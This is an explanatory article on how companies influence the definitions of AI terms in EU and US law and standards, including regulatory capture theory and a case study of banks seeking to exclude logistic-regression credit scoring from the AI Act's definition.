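# Industry influence over the definitions of AI terms in standards and law

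## How definitions in standards and law create obligations

Laws and technical standards on artificial intelligence (AI) use defined terms to set out who and what their requirements cover. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" AI systems and a separate set on providers of "general-purpose" AI models. (An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs; an AI system is a working product built around one or more models.) The Act also exempts some "open source" models from part of the documentation required for others. California regulates the developers of "frontier" models, meaning those among the most capable of their time. A company whose product falls outside the defined term has no duties under the rule, so companies that build or use AI care about the wording. Many lobby legislators over it or send employees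 to the committees that draft it.

Observers disagree about how much companies have shaped the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, has complained that a few large companies dominate European standard-setting for AI. The European Commission told an official inquiry into the complaint that drafting the standards requires industry expertise, and that companies can reasonably take an active part because they are the standards' main users.

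### What a definition does

Suppose a legislature orders a yearly audit of every AI system that "approves loans". An online lender's software grants loans with no employee involved. A bank's software produces a decision, and a loan officer confirms it with a click, usually without opening the file. A credit union's software produces a score, and an officer reads the application and decides. The rule plainly covers the online lender and the bank, but the credit union can argue that a score is not an approval.

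Now the legislature rewrites the rule to cover systems that approve loans "without human review". The bank is no longer covered because an officer clicks to approve its loans. The credit union is no longer covered either, and it no longer needs its argument. Only the online lender still owes an audit, which it can avoid by hiring a clerk to press "confirm". The audit requirement itself hasn't changed, and the bank's applicants face the same software with the same errors as before.

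A further definition could undo the change. If the legislature defined "human review" as a decision by a person with the time, information and authority to overrule the software, the rule would cover the bank again, and the clerk's click would not exempt the online lender. The wording that determines whom a rule covers may therefore be in an annex or a guideline, one or two levels below the definition of the main term.

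The rule must also specify who owes the audit. If the software's developer owes it, one vendor can pay for one audit and sell the audited product to a hundred banks, whereas if the user owes it, each bank must pay for its own audit and needs technical details that only the vendor has. The AI Act distinguishes the two as the "provider", which develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses a system in its work.

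When a law requires an audit, someone has to define the term, which could mean a vendor's own checklist or a month of testing by outsiders. If the legislature leaves the definition to a technical standard, the people who write the standard decide what the auditor looks for, and therefore what counts as compliance.

### Who writes the definitions

Legislatures write definitions that are legally binding on their own. In the EU, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amend and adopt them and can change them later. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems.

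Several of the best-known disputes over AI terms took place in legislatures, not standards bodies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose AI models to the Commission's 2021 proposal. They also rewrote the definition of "AI system", and California's legislature wrote its own definition of "frontier model". Evidence of company influence on those terms has to be sought in the lobbying of lawmakers, because lists of technical committee members are little help.

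Formal standards bodies work through committees of national delegations, and their standards are voluntary until a law, a contract or a court gives them force. The two most important committees for AI are ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21. SC 42 is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and its standards include ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI concepts. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. JTC 21 writes its own standards and can also adopt SC 42's. A European Commission overview from about 2022 lists ISO/IEC 22989 among the texts JTC 21 had selected for adoption.

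The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a standards body too, but it is also a government agency. Its staff draft documents such as the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, take public comments and publish the result without a vote by national delegations. Following these documents is voluntary.

Private and intergovernmental organisations also define terms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a definition of "AI system" in 2019. The Open Source Initiative, a US non-profit, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. Neither organisation can fine anyone, but the OECD's definition is influential because governments agreed to it, and the Open Source Initiative's is influential because many software developers have long accepted its judgement of what counts as open source.

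### How a formal standard is made

EN 18286 went through the whole procedure, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the AI Act. It covers quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, documents and maintains its products.

Work on a standard starts with a proposal that sets its title and scope. In SC 42, the national members vote on each proposal. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2023, the committee agreed to launch ballots on guidance for human oversight of AI systems and on four other subjects. In Europe, the Commission can prompt the work with a formal request, as it did for EN 18286.

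A working group of experts then writes the text. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, nominate the experts, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the outcome. In *European standardization in flux*, the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge (2026) describe such experts as negotiating every part of a standard, including its scope and key definitions. JTC 21's working group 2 wrote EN 18286. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, convenes that group.

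The draft then goes to the full committee, where delegations represent countries, not employers. The delegations submit comments, and the drafters revise the text. They aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Because this doesn't require unanimity, an unpopular definition can pass if no one keeps opposing it. A determined minority can still delay a definition for a long time.

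The public enquiry comes next, and anyone with an interest may read the draft and comment. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), a catalogue entry from a company that sells CEN documents. The work was already late, and earlier that month the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the AI standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

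Finally, the national bodies vote; companies have no vote of their own. The ballot on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Outsiders see little of the drafting before the enquiry stage. CEN and CENELEC rules keep working documents inside the cooperating organisations, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The European Commission told the inquiry that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but no other affiliation. It is therefore hard to find out whether a company proposed a particular phrase in a European standard, or which company did.

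### How a European standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI writes at the Commission's request to give technical detail to an EU law. The arrangement dates from 1985, when the EU began to limit product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the detail to standards. Hennessy and Mügge draw several reasons for this delegation from earlier research. Experts know things that lawmakers do not, and a committee can update a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. Policymakers may also prefer to have sensitive questions settled as technical ones, away from public scrutiny. Critics object to settling questions this way when they concern discrimination or fundamental rights.

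The legal route begins with a standardisation request from the Commission. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025 with a version for the high-risk requirements in the final law. Commission officials attend as non-voting observers while JTC 21, their joint committee, drafts the standards. The officials explain the law and point out problems. In February 2025, about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts at once.

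The Commission maintains that it may not interfere in technical content as long as the drafting follows EU law and the content meets the legal requirements. Hennessy and Mügge nevertheless conclude that the EU has intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways by taking an active part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The EU is therefore an outside influence on these standards, as companies are.

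Once a standard is finished, the Commission assesses whether it covers the requirements of the law, and can reject it because of how it defines a term. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, was unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, which obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. It found that the standard and the Act rest on different concepts of "risk" and pursue different objectives. It asked for a new standard, EN 18286, focused on what its *General FAQ* calls "regulatory compliance with the AI Act".

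If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard confers a presumption of conformity only after this citation, meaning that a product that follows it is legally assumed to meet the requirements it covers. EN 18286 reached this stage on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider may show compliance without following a cited standard, but it then has to make the whole case itself. Member states and the Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

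In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish contract dispute between a builder and its supplier over defective stone fill, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes its reference, so the Court may interpret it. The Court also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting of such standards in detail.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which the public normally has to buy. The Court held that the rule of law and free access to the law create an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

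Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission disagree about whether that second judgment also gives the public access to drafting documents. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the public has an overriding interest in knowing the affiliations of experts who write rules with legal effect. The Commission replies that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. On this view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law, and the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC weigh against releasing them. The public would then have a right to read a definition only after the committee has chosen it.

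The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, looked into the group's complaint. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to get the organisations that develop the AI standards to be more open, according to her office's announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### How voluntary definitions become binding

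JTC 21 is preparing a technical report that gives an overview of the AI Act standards and their key terms. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report contains no requirements and "will not lead to presumption of conformity". Definitions in such a document, or in one from NIST or the OECD, bind people only when someone with authority over those people adopts the wording.

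Legislators can borrow definitions by copying them. According to the European Commission overview, the Commission based the definition of AI in its 2021 proposal for binding legislation on the OECD's, which governments had adopted as non-binding guidance. A company that helped shape the OECD's wording would therefore have influenced the proposal before the Commission began drafting it.

Legislators can also refer to an outside document. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, made the latest version of NIST's framework one of the standards for judging a company's risk management. Unlike text copied into a law, a reference to "the latest version" covers each new revision, so NIST's staff could change what a Colorado company had to do without a vote in the state legislature. The EU's citation names a dated edition, EN 18286:2026, and a revised edition needs its own citation.

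Contracts can also turn a standard's definitions into obligations, on a smaller scale. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The contract then obliges the supplier to have a management system based on that standard's concept of risk, which the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. A court may also consider what a respected standard would have required when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, even if the developer never promised to follow it.

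## What counts as industry influence and how it can be shown

A company influences a definition when its actions cause the wording to differ from what it would otherwise have been. This is true even if the company gets only part of what it asked for and nobody else is worse off. Suppose a draft law measures the training of an AI model in operations per second, but the drafters meant the total number of operations. If a chip maker's letter leads them to fix the mistake, the chip maker has influenced the definition.

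Most published figures on companies and AI rules measure things other than influence over definitions, such as participation. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, researchers searched LinkedIn and other sites for people involved in JTC 21. Of the 143 they found, 78 worked for corporations or consultancies, and some companies had several employees among them. The sample is partial, because the Commission spoke of more than 200 experts and Hennessy and Mügge report over 1,000.

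Other figures measure access or effort. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), 78% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinationals, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. These figures give good reason to look for influence, but companies can have this access and spend this much without changing a definition.

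A company can also get the wording it wants without causing it, if officials wanted the same thing for their own reasons. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) points out that studies of lobbying usually look at issues on which a group lobbied, so researchers know little about how often groups reach their goals without lobbying. If that happens often, a match between a company's wishes and the final text is weak evidence of influence.

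### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than influence. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and made to serve the companies it regulates, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

Anyone who alleges capture on these terms has to do three things: state the public interest specifically enough for others to dispute it, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. A company that asked for a narrower definition and got it may have improved the law, in which case there was no capture. There is also no capture when a definition suits an industry that did nothing to bring it about, which can happen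 because officials made a mistake or because a rule that serves the public also serves companies.

Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars have often accepted much weaker evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway regulator, predicting that it would come to take the railways' view. Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, although it contains only a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome.

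In the older theory of capture, established companies sought strict rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies make rules weaker or cheaper to follow. Narrowing a definition could have that effect. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off than with no rule, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the rule were abolished or replaced.

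The public interest is the hardest part to identify. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, suggests inferring it from the intent of the statutes that legislatures have passed. This works fairly well for a technical standard, since a reader can compare JTC 21's drafts with the AI Act, but it works badly when the disputed term is in the Act itself, because companies may have helped to write the text used to judge the public interest.

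### Four tests

It is easier to establish influence on a single definition, which requires no theory of the public interest. The evidence should pass four tests:

1. The company stated its position, in a record that survives, before the text changed.
2. The text then moved towards that position.
3. Something connects the company to the change, such as copied wording, the record of a meeting or a participant's testimony.
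4. Rival explanations fail to account for the change.

A consultation response can record a company's position, as can a private document that later became public, such as the paper OpenAI sent to EU officials in 2022. An odd phrase that appears first in a company's letter and then in the law is strong evidence of influence, whereas a meeting record shows only that the company had an opportunity to influence the drafters. The most common alternative explanations are that the drafters' own experts found the same fault in the definition, that the drafters wanted to match an international definition, and that a government hoped to help its national industry. The last explanation doesn't rule out industry influence, because a company may have persuaded the government to help.

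Suppose a labour ministry drafts a rule on "automated hiring tools", which it defines as any software that sorts job applicants. In March, a company that sells calendar software to recruiters files a public comment asking the ministry to leave out tools that only arrange applications by date. In September, the ministry publishes the final rule, which covers only software that "scores or rejects" applicants. The rule no longer covers the company's product, and the company tells its customers that its comment led to the change.

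The company had a recorded position, and the text moved towards it. But the phrase "scores or rejects" does not appear in the company's comment, the ministry has no record of a meeting, and no official remembers the company. The files also contain a memo from January, two months before the comment, in which a ministry lawyer warns that the draft would cover ordinary spreadsheets and recommends "scores or rejects", a phrase from a neighbouring country's law. The memo accounts for the whole change, so the company's boast, like Olney's letter, is weak evidence of influence.

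If the lawyer had written the memo in April, attached the company's comment and borrowed its wording, the company would have influenced the definition, though it would not have captured the ministry. This would count as influence even if the lawyer was right to agree with the company.

Evidence that fails these tests leaves influence unproven but doesn't rule it out. Officials don't log every phone call, and CEN and CENELEC keep their working drafts confidential. The tests also depend on a change in the text, so they miss a company that prevented a change or shaped the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and shape the draft from the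 start.

Shared assumptions are harder still to trace. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 to identify the dominant understandings of AI, including industry-framed ideas of the public interest. A senator who already thinks about AI in a company's terms might write that company's definition without any prompting. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if companies had deliberately shaped prevailing opinion for their own benefit, at the public's expense.

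### Comparing comments with final texts

The most systematic evidence on whether comments change rules comes from EU regulation in general. In *Does Access Mean Success?*, Logeart (2024) studied 482 sets of detailed rules from 2015 to 2023, of a kind the Commission adopts without a vote in the Parliament or the Council. For each set, the Commission published a complete draft, took comments for four weeks and then adopted a final text. Logeart identified the changes to the binding parts and searched for matching language in 129,153 comments, then repeated the comparison using the language model GPT-4 to allow more flexible matching.

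Comments from organisations that had met Commissioners or the heads of Commission departments were 25% more likely to succeed than similar comments on the same rules from organisations that had not. Logeart used a change of Commission during the period to investigate why. The evidence, which Logeart calls suggestive, pointed to current political connections more than to the information the organisations supplied.

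This design covers the recorded position and how the text changed. Reused wording is some evidence of a causal link, and matching similar comments rules out some rival explanations. But the result is an average, so it can't establish that a particular company caused a particular phrase. The design also misses any lobbying before the draft was published.

The comparable work on AI is rougher. About 10,000 people and organisations sent comments to the White House before it issued its AI Action Plan, an advisory document, in July 2025. *AI in every home*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compared the plan with the 755 comments that came from organisations. The plan reflected common requests for data centres, energy and AI training for workers. It also prioritised opposing "woke AI", which only a few organisations had emphasised, and left out the privacy legislation and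 the guardrails on high-risk uses that many had wanted. IAPP had no earlier draft to compare, so its analysis shows where the plan and the comments agree, but not whether the comments influenced the plan. Governments also have their own aims, as the "woke AI" passages illustrate.

### What AI policy experts report

Much of what researchers know about the methods of AI companies comes from interviews. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), conducted 17 interviews about US policy on general-purpose AI. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in the EU or the UK. They approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts most often named these channels of influence:

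| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
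| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsoring content and co-hosting events with news outlets | 7 |

Only one expert mentioned procedural obstruction, suggesting that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. Another interviewee, from a European think tank, described attempts to weaken the AI Act through its definitions, by widening the open source exemption and raising the computing threshold for advanced models.

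The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was small and not random, and because the interviews were anonymous, readers can't check what a given expert could have seen. Some testimony also overlaps with press coverage. Two experts independently cited the same former French official who lobbied for the start-up Mistral, a case Bloomberg had already reported. Interviews like these can suggest where to look for a causal link to a particular definition, but they seldom establish one.

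Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they don't require intent or repetition. Even so, most of their interviewees did not believe that US policy at the time on general-purpose AI reflected capture, though many worried about the level of industry influence.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues reach a more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identify 249 instances of "capture mechanisms" and want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. One of their most frequent categories includes violations and contentious readings of privacy, copyright and labour law. Breaking a privacy law does not change the law, so many of the 249 instances would fail the four tests.

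### The case for industry expertise

Few people in this debate want to exclude companies entirely. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. The argument for giving companies a large role in writing definitions is that they have technical knowledge, that the terms need to be workable, and that companies have to adopt the result.

Companies have technical knowledge that officials lack. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's majority among JTC 21's participants is "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In a policy brief for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, von Knebel argues that anticipating new risks may require people close to frontier development, whom regulators struggle to hire because companies pay more. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says these experts "are not disinterested". Companies can also choose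 what to share. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees noted that OpenAI disclosed little about its GPT-4 model compared with earlier ones. Consulting academics only partly solves these problems, because companies fund or carry out much of the research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies directly influence the evidence base.

Expertise does not fully explain companies' success with regulators either. Logeart cites an earlier study of nine environmental consultations in which business groups were more likely to succeed even on issues where they lacked expertise. Technical knowledge also cannot answer some questions. An engineer can measure how often a hiring system rejects women, but Hennessy and Mügge argue that how much bias is acceptable is an ethical question.

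The case for workable terms is stronger. If a law applied to models with "human-level reasoning", developers wouldn't know which models it covered, and their engineers would spot the problem early. But a term can also be easy to apply because it requires little. Shrishak observes that the closer a standard is to a company's internal policy, the easier it is for that company to comply. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Regulators, auditors and smaller firms can also test whether a term is workable.

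Adoption matters most for voluntary standards, which have little effect if companies ignore them. It matters less for a harmonised standard, because the presumption of conformity gives companies a strong reason to follow it whoever wrote it. The job applicants and patients whom an AI system assesses never adopt a standard, but a standard's definition of bias affects how the system may treat them. These arguments justify consulting companies early and thoroughly, but not giving them most of the seats.

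### Companies want different definitions

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, in *The People Have Spoken*, found that the private sector was far from united in its submissions on the AI Action Plan. An exemption for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, does not directly benefit a company that keeps its model's parameters secret, while a company that releases them wants "open source" defined broadly enough to include its model. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the large developers of general-purpose AI wanted the AI Act's rules to apply only to the companies deploying it. A hospital that buys an AI product would rather the rules applied to the developer.

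Companies' interests also differ by size. Shrishak says that internationally compatible standards are most useful to companies operating in several jurisdictions, and less useful to small firms. Outside the AI industry, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens. Any of these interests may have asked for a change that an observer attributes to an AI company.

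When companies ask for opposite things, almost any final text will match what one of them requested. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed", because every regulation redistributes income. Anyone claiming influence therefore has to identify the company, the words it asked for and when it asked, and also consider the companies that asked for something else and lost.

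## The definition of an AI system

The AI Act's bans, high-risk requirements and transparency rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets its definition of an "AI system". Modern chatbots are widely accepted as AI, so much of the dispute over the definition has concerned older software, such as the statistical formulas banks use to score borrowers.

### The main definitions compared

The OECD defined an AI system in 2019. SC 42 published ISO/IEC's vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, in 2022, and NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and Article 3(1) of the AI Act followed. Custis, Walker and colleagues reproduce both OECD versions in a collection of AI definitions for Aspen Digital, a US policy programme.

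| Definition | Kind of system | Objectives | What it does | Autonomy and adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "machine-based" | "human-defined" | makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | "engineered" | "human-defined" | "generates outputs" | "varying levels of automation" (in a note) |
| NIST, 2023 | "engineered or machine-based" | "a given set" | generates outputs | "varying levels of autonomy" |
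| OECD, 2023 | "machine-based" | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | systems "vary" in both |
| AI Act, 2024 | "machine-based" | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | "varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

The first three definitions describe what the software produces. On a literal reading, the ISO/IEC wording covers a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales, because the spreadsheet is an engineered system that generates forecasts for an objective somebody chose. The OECD's revision and the AI Act also describe how the software produces its output, requiring that it "infers" the output from the input it receives. They also drop the requirement that people define the objectives, since a trained system can pursue goals that nobody wrote down.

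Not everyone in the industry likes the revision. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who wrote one of the entries in Custis and colleagues' collection, calls the changes "striking and problematic" because they use machine-learning terms confusingly.

### Inference, autonomy and adaptiveness

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat inference as the indispensable condition in the EU definition and the one that separates AI from other software. The Commission reads inference as covering both how a system produces outputs from inputs while in use and, earlier, developers' use of a technique that derives the model or algorithm from data or encoded knowledge.

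Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, names two kinds of technique. Machine learning finds patterns in data. "Logic- and knowledge-based approaches" draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded. The same recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which is hard to reconcile with including the second kind.

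The autonomy condition excludes very little. The recital requires only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission considers this met even when a person types in every input, provided nobody specifies the output exactly. ISO/IEC 22989 defines autonomy much more narrowly, as a system's ability to change its own intended use or goal without outside control. An ordinary recruitment or credit-scoring product would not meet that definition, so the ISO/IEC note on AI systems refers to "automation" instead. JTC 21, which selected the ISO/IEC vocabulary for adoption in Europe, has to distinguish the two meanings.

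Under the Act, an AI system "may" be adaptive, meaning that it keeps learning after deployment, but it doesn't have to be. A developer therefore can't escape the definition by freezing a model before selling it.

### Where the wording came from

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, kept 37, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found that most official definitions derive from OECD texts, which drew on Russell and Norvig's university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. ISO/IEC 22989 refers to the OECD's 2019 work in an annex, and NIST describes its definition as "adapted from" the OECD and ISO/IEC.

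The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions of an AI system. The OECD said in 2024 that it had revised its definition partly to help align it with work under way in the EU, and the final AI Act closely followed the revised text.

This history supports the rival explanation that legislators wanted a term they could share with other countries. Recital 12 says the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". Companies that sell in many countries wanted the same thing. BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, recommended the OECD's definition in its comments on a 2023 bill outside the EU, according to Custis and colleagues. But dozens of governments had endorsed that definition four years earlier, so the match between BSA's preference and the AI Act is weak evidence of BSA's influence.

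Companies also took part in the OECD's own work. The expert group behind the 2019 text had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities. Some OECD experts have worked in more than one of these sectors. Christine Custis, who served on an OECD expert group on trustworthy AI, had worked at IBM and at the Partnership on AI, a multi-sector non-profit coalition. This shows that companies participated, but Sun and colleagues, who trace phrases from document to document, don't identify a company as the source of any of them.

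### How the EU text changed

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 combined an OECD-style definition with an annex of techniques. Software counted as AI if its developers had used any technique in the annex and it generated outputs for human-defined objectives. The annex included machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". A bank that fitted a scoring formula to past loans was using a statistical approach, so its software was covered.

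In December 2022 the Council removed the annex, which took statistical approaches out of the definition. The Council's text covered systems with "elements of autonomy" that used machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches to infer how to achieve their objectives. The member governments said they wanted to separate AI more clearly from simpler software.

The Parliament's June 2023 version named no techniques in the definition and stayed closer to the OECD's, with a "machine-based system" that generates outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". The Parliament's text included "explicit or implicit objectives" five months before the OECD published its revision, and the Council had used "infers" even earlier. The final definition combines the Parliament's and the Council's wording, and Recital 12 brings back the Council's two families of technique as explanation.

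The definition had clearly covered the formulas that banks fit to data, but these changes made it unclear whether it still did. The text no longer included statistical approaches, but it still included machine learning, and fitting a formula to data is a basic form of machine learning.

After the political agreement of December 2023, but before the Act became final, the European Banking Federation and other financial associations issued the *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024). They wanted lawmakers to amend the recital to separate AI from "traditional techniques when the latter are used in isolation", and so protect existing credit scoring. Recital 12 does distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems", but it mentions neither regression nor credit scoring. The banks had not got what they needed from the law, so they turned to the guidelines that the Act required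 the Commission to write.

### Logistic regression in credit scoring

Logistic regression can turn facts about a borrower into a chance of default. A lender might calculate a score z = −3 + 0.8m + 2d, where m is the number of missed payments and d is the borrower's debt as a share of yearly income, and then convert it into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For a borrower with two missed payments and debts worth half a year's income, z is −0.4 and the chance of default is about 40%. An analyst decides which facts to use, but software finds the numbers −3, 0.8 and 2 by fitting the formula to the lender's past loans.

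The Commission's guidelines describe this kind of fitting as supervised learning, in which software learns from past cases that come with the correct answer. The scoring system therefore seems to qualify under the wording of Article 3(1), because it produces a prediction that nobody specified in advance, using a method derived from data. If the analyst had picked the same three numbers by hand, each borrower's score would not change, but the system would rest on human rules and fall outside the Act.

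The guidelines nevertheless put "linear or logistic regression methods" outside the definition. The Commission accepts that such methods can infer, but reasons that they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats their long-established use as a sign of this. Article 3(1) has no exception for old methods. The key sentence in the guidelines can also be read as excluding only systems that speed up or improve traditional methods such as regression, in which case the definition would still cover a regression that scores borrowers. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties similarly argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression used to make decisions remains within the Act.

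The evidence that banks influenced this passage is good, though incomplete. Well before the guidelines, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that banks had been trying to exclude such techniques since negotiations over the law began. The banks were losing at that point, as the Commission had recently told member states' representatives that it considered the techniques to be AI.

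The Commission was consulting on the guidelines at about the same time. In its questionnaire, which is preserved in the Association for Financial Markets in Europe's response (AFME, 2024), the Commission acknowledged that logistic regression had "triggered questions". The Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, said the Act should also leave out linear regression, deterministic models and supervised machine learning (IIF, 2024). That would have excluded many medical-imaging and fraud-detection systems, which the Commission uses as examples of AI.

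Two months later the Commission had changed its position. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 5 February that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression was holding up the guidelines, which the Commission published the next day. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) said the exclusion was made "as requested by the financial sectors, most notably banks".

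The banks stated a position, and within about two months the Commission had dropped the opposite position and adopted theirs. The evidence linking the two is a specialist journalist's reporting, not a leaked draft or a phrase copied from a bank's letter. A wish to match the OECD can't explain the change, because the OECD's definition has no exception for regression.

A better rival explanation is that officials agreed with the banks on the merits. In an opinion on amendments to the AI Act, the European Central Bank (2026) recommended excluding these models from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring. It argued that a small, stable set of parameters fully explains how they work, and that the Act's stricter rules target "black-box" systems. The opinion came a year after the guidelines, so it didn't cause them, but it suggests that a public supervisor can reach the banks'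 conclusion for its own reasons. The guidelines also exclude some machine learning in weather simulation and satellite communications, which has nothing to do with lending, so officials may have been looking for a general principle. Even so, the timing makes it likely that the banks' campaign had some effect on the guidelines.

Whether the exclusion makes sense depends on what the rules are for. A transparent formula is easier to check than a neural network, but it can still rest on faulty records or penalise people for living in a poor district. Banks reply that they already validate and monitor these models under financial regulation. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) lists independent reviews, regular back-testing and audit trails, and warns of duplicate regulation. The European Central Bank also worries about unnecessary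 burdens, but acknowledges that banking supervisors "do not have the same mandate and supervisory priorities" as the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and generally won't or can't pursue breaches of it. If the Act doesn't cover regression-based scoring, existing supervision replaces only part of the protection borrowers lose.

The banks' success could also be reversed. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* describes the guidelines as "designed to evolve over time". In April 2026 the German committee, writing for banks and insurers, said it saw signs that the Commission's AI Office was reconsidering. It asked for confirmation that stand-alone regression stays outside the definition, but accepted that a regression model may belong to an AI system if other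 components retrain it regularly or generate its inputs.

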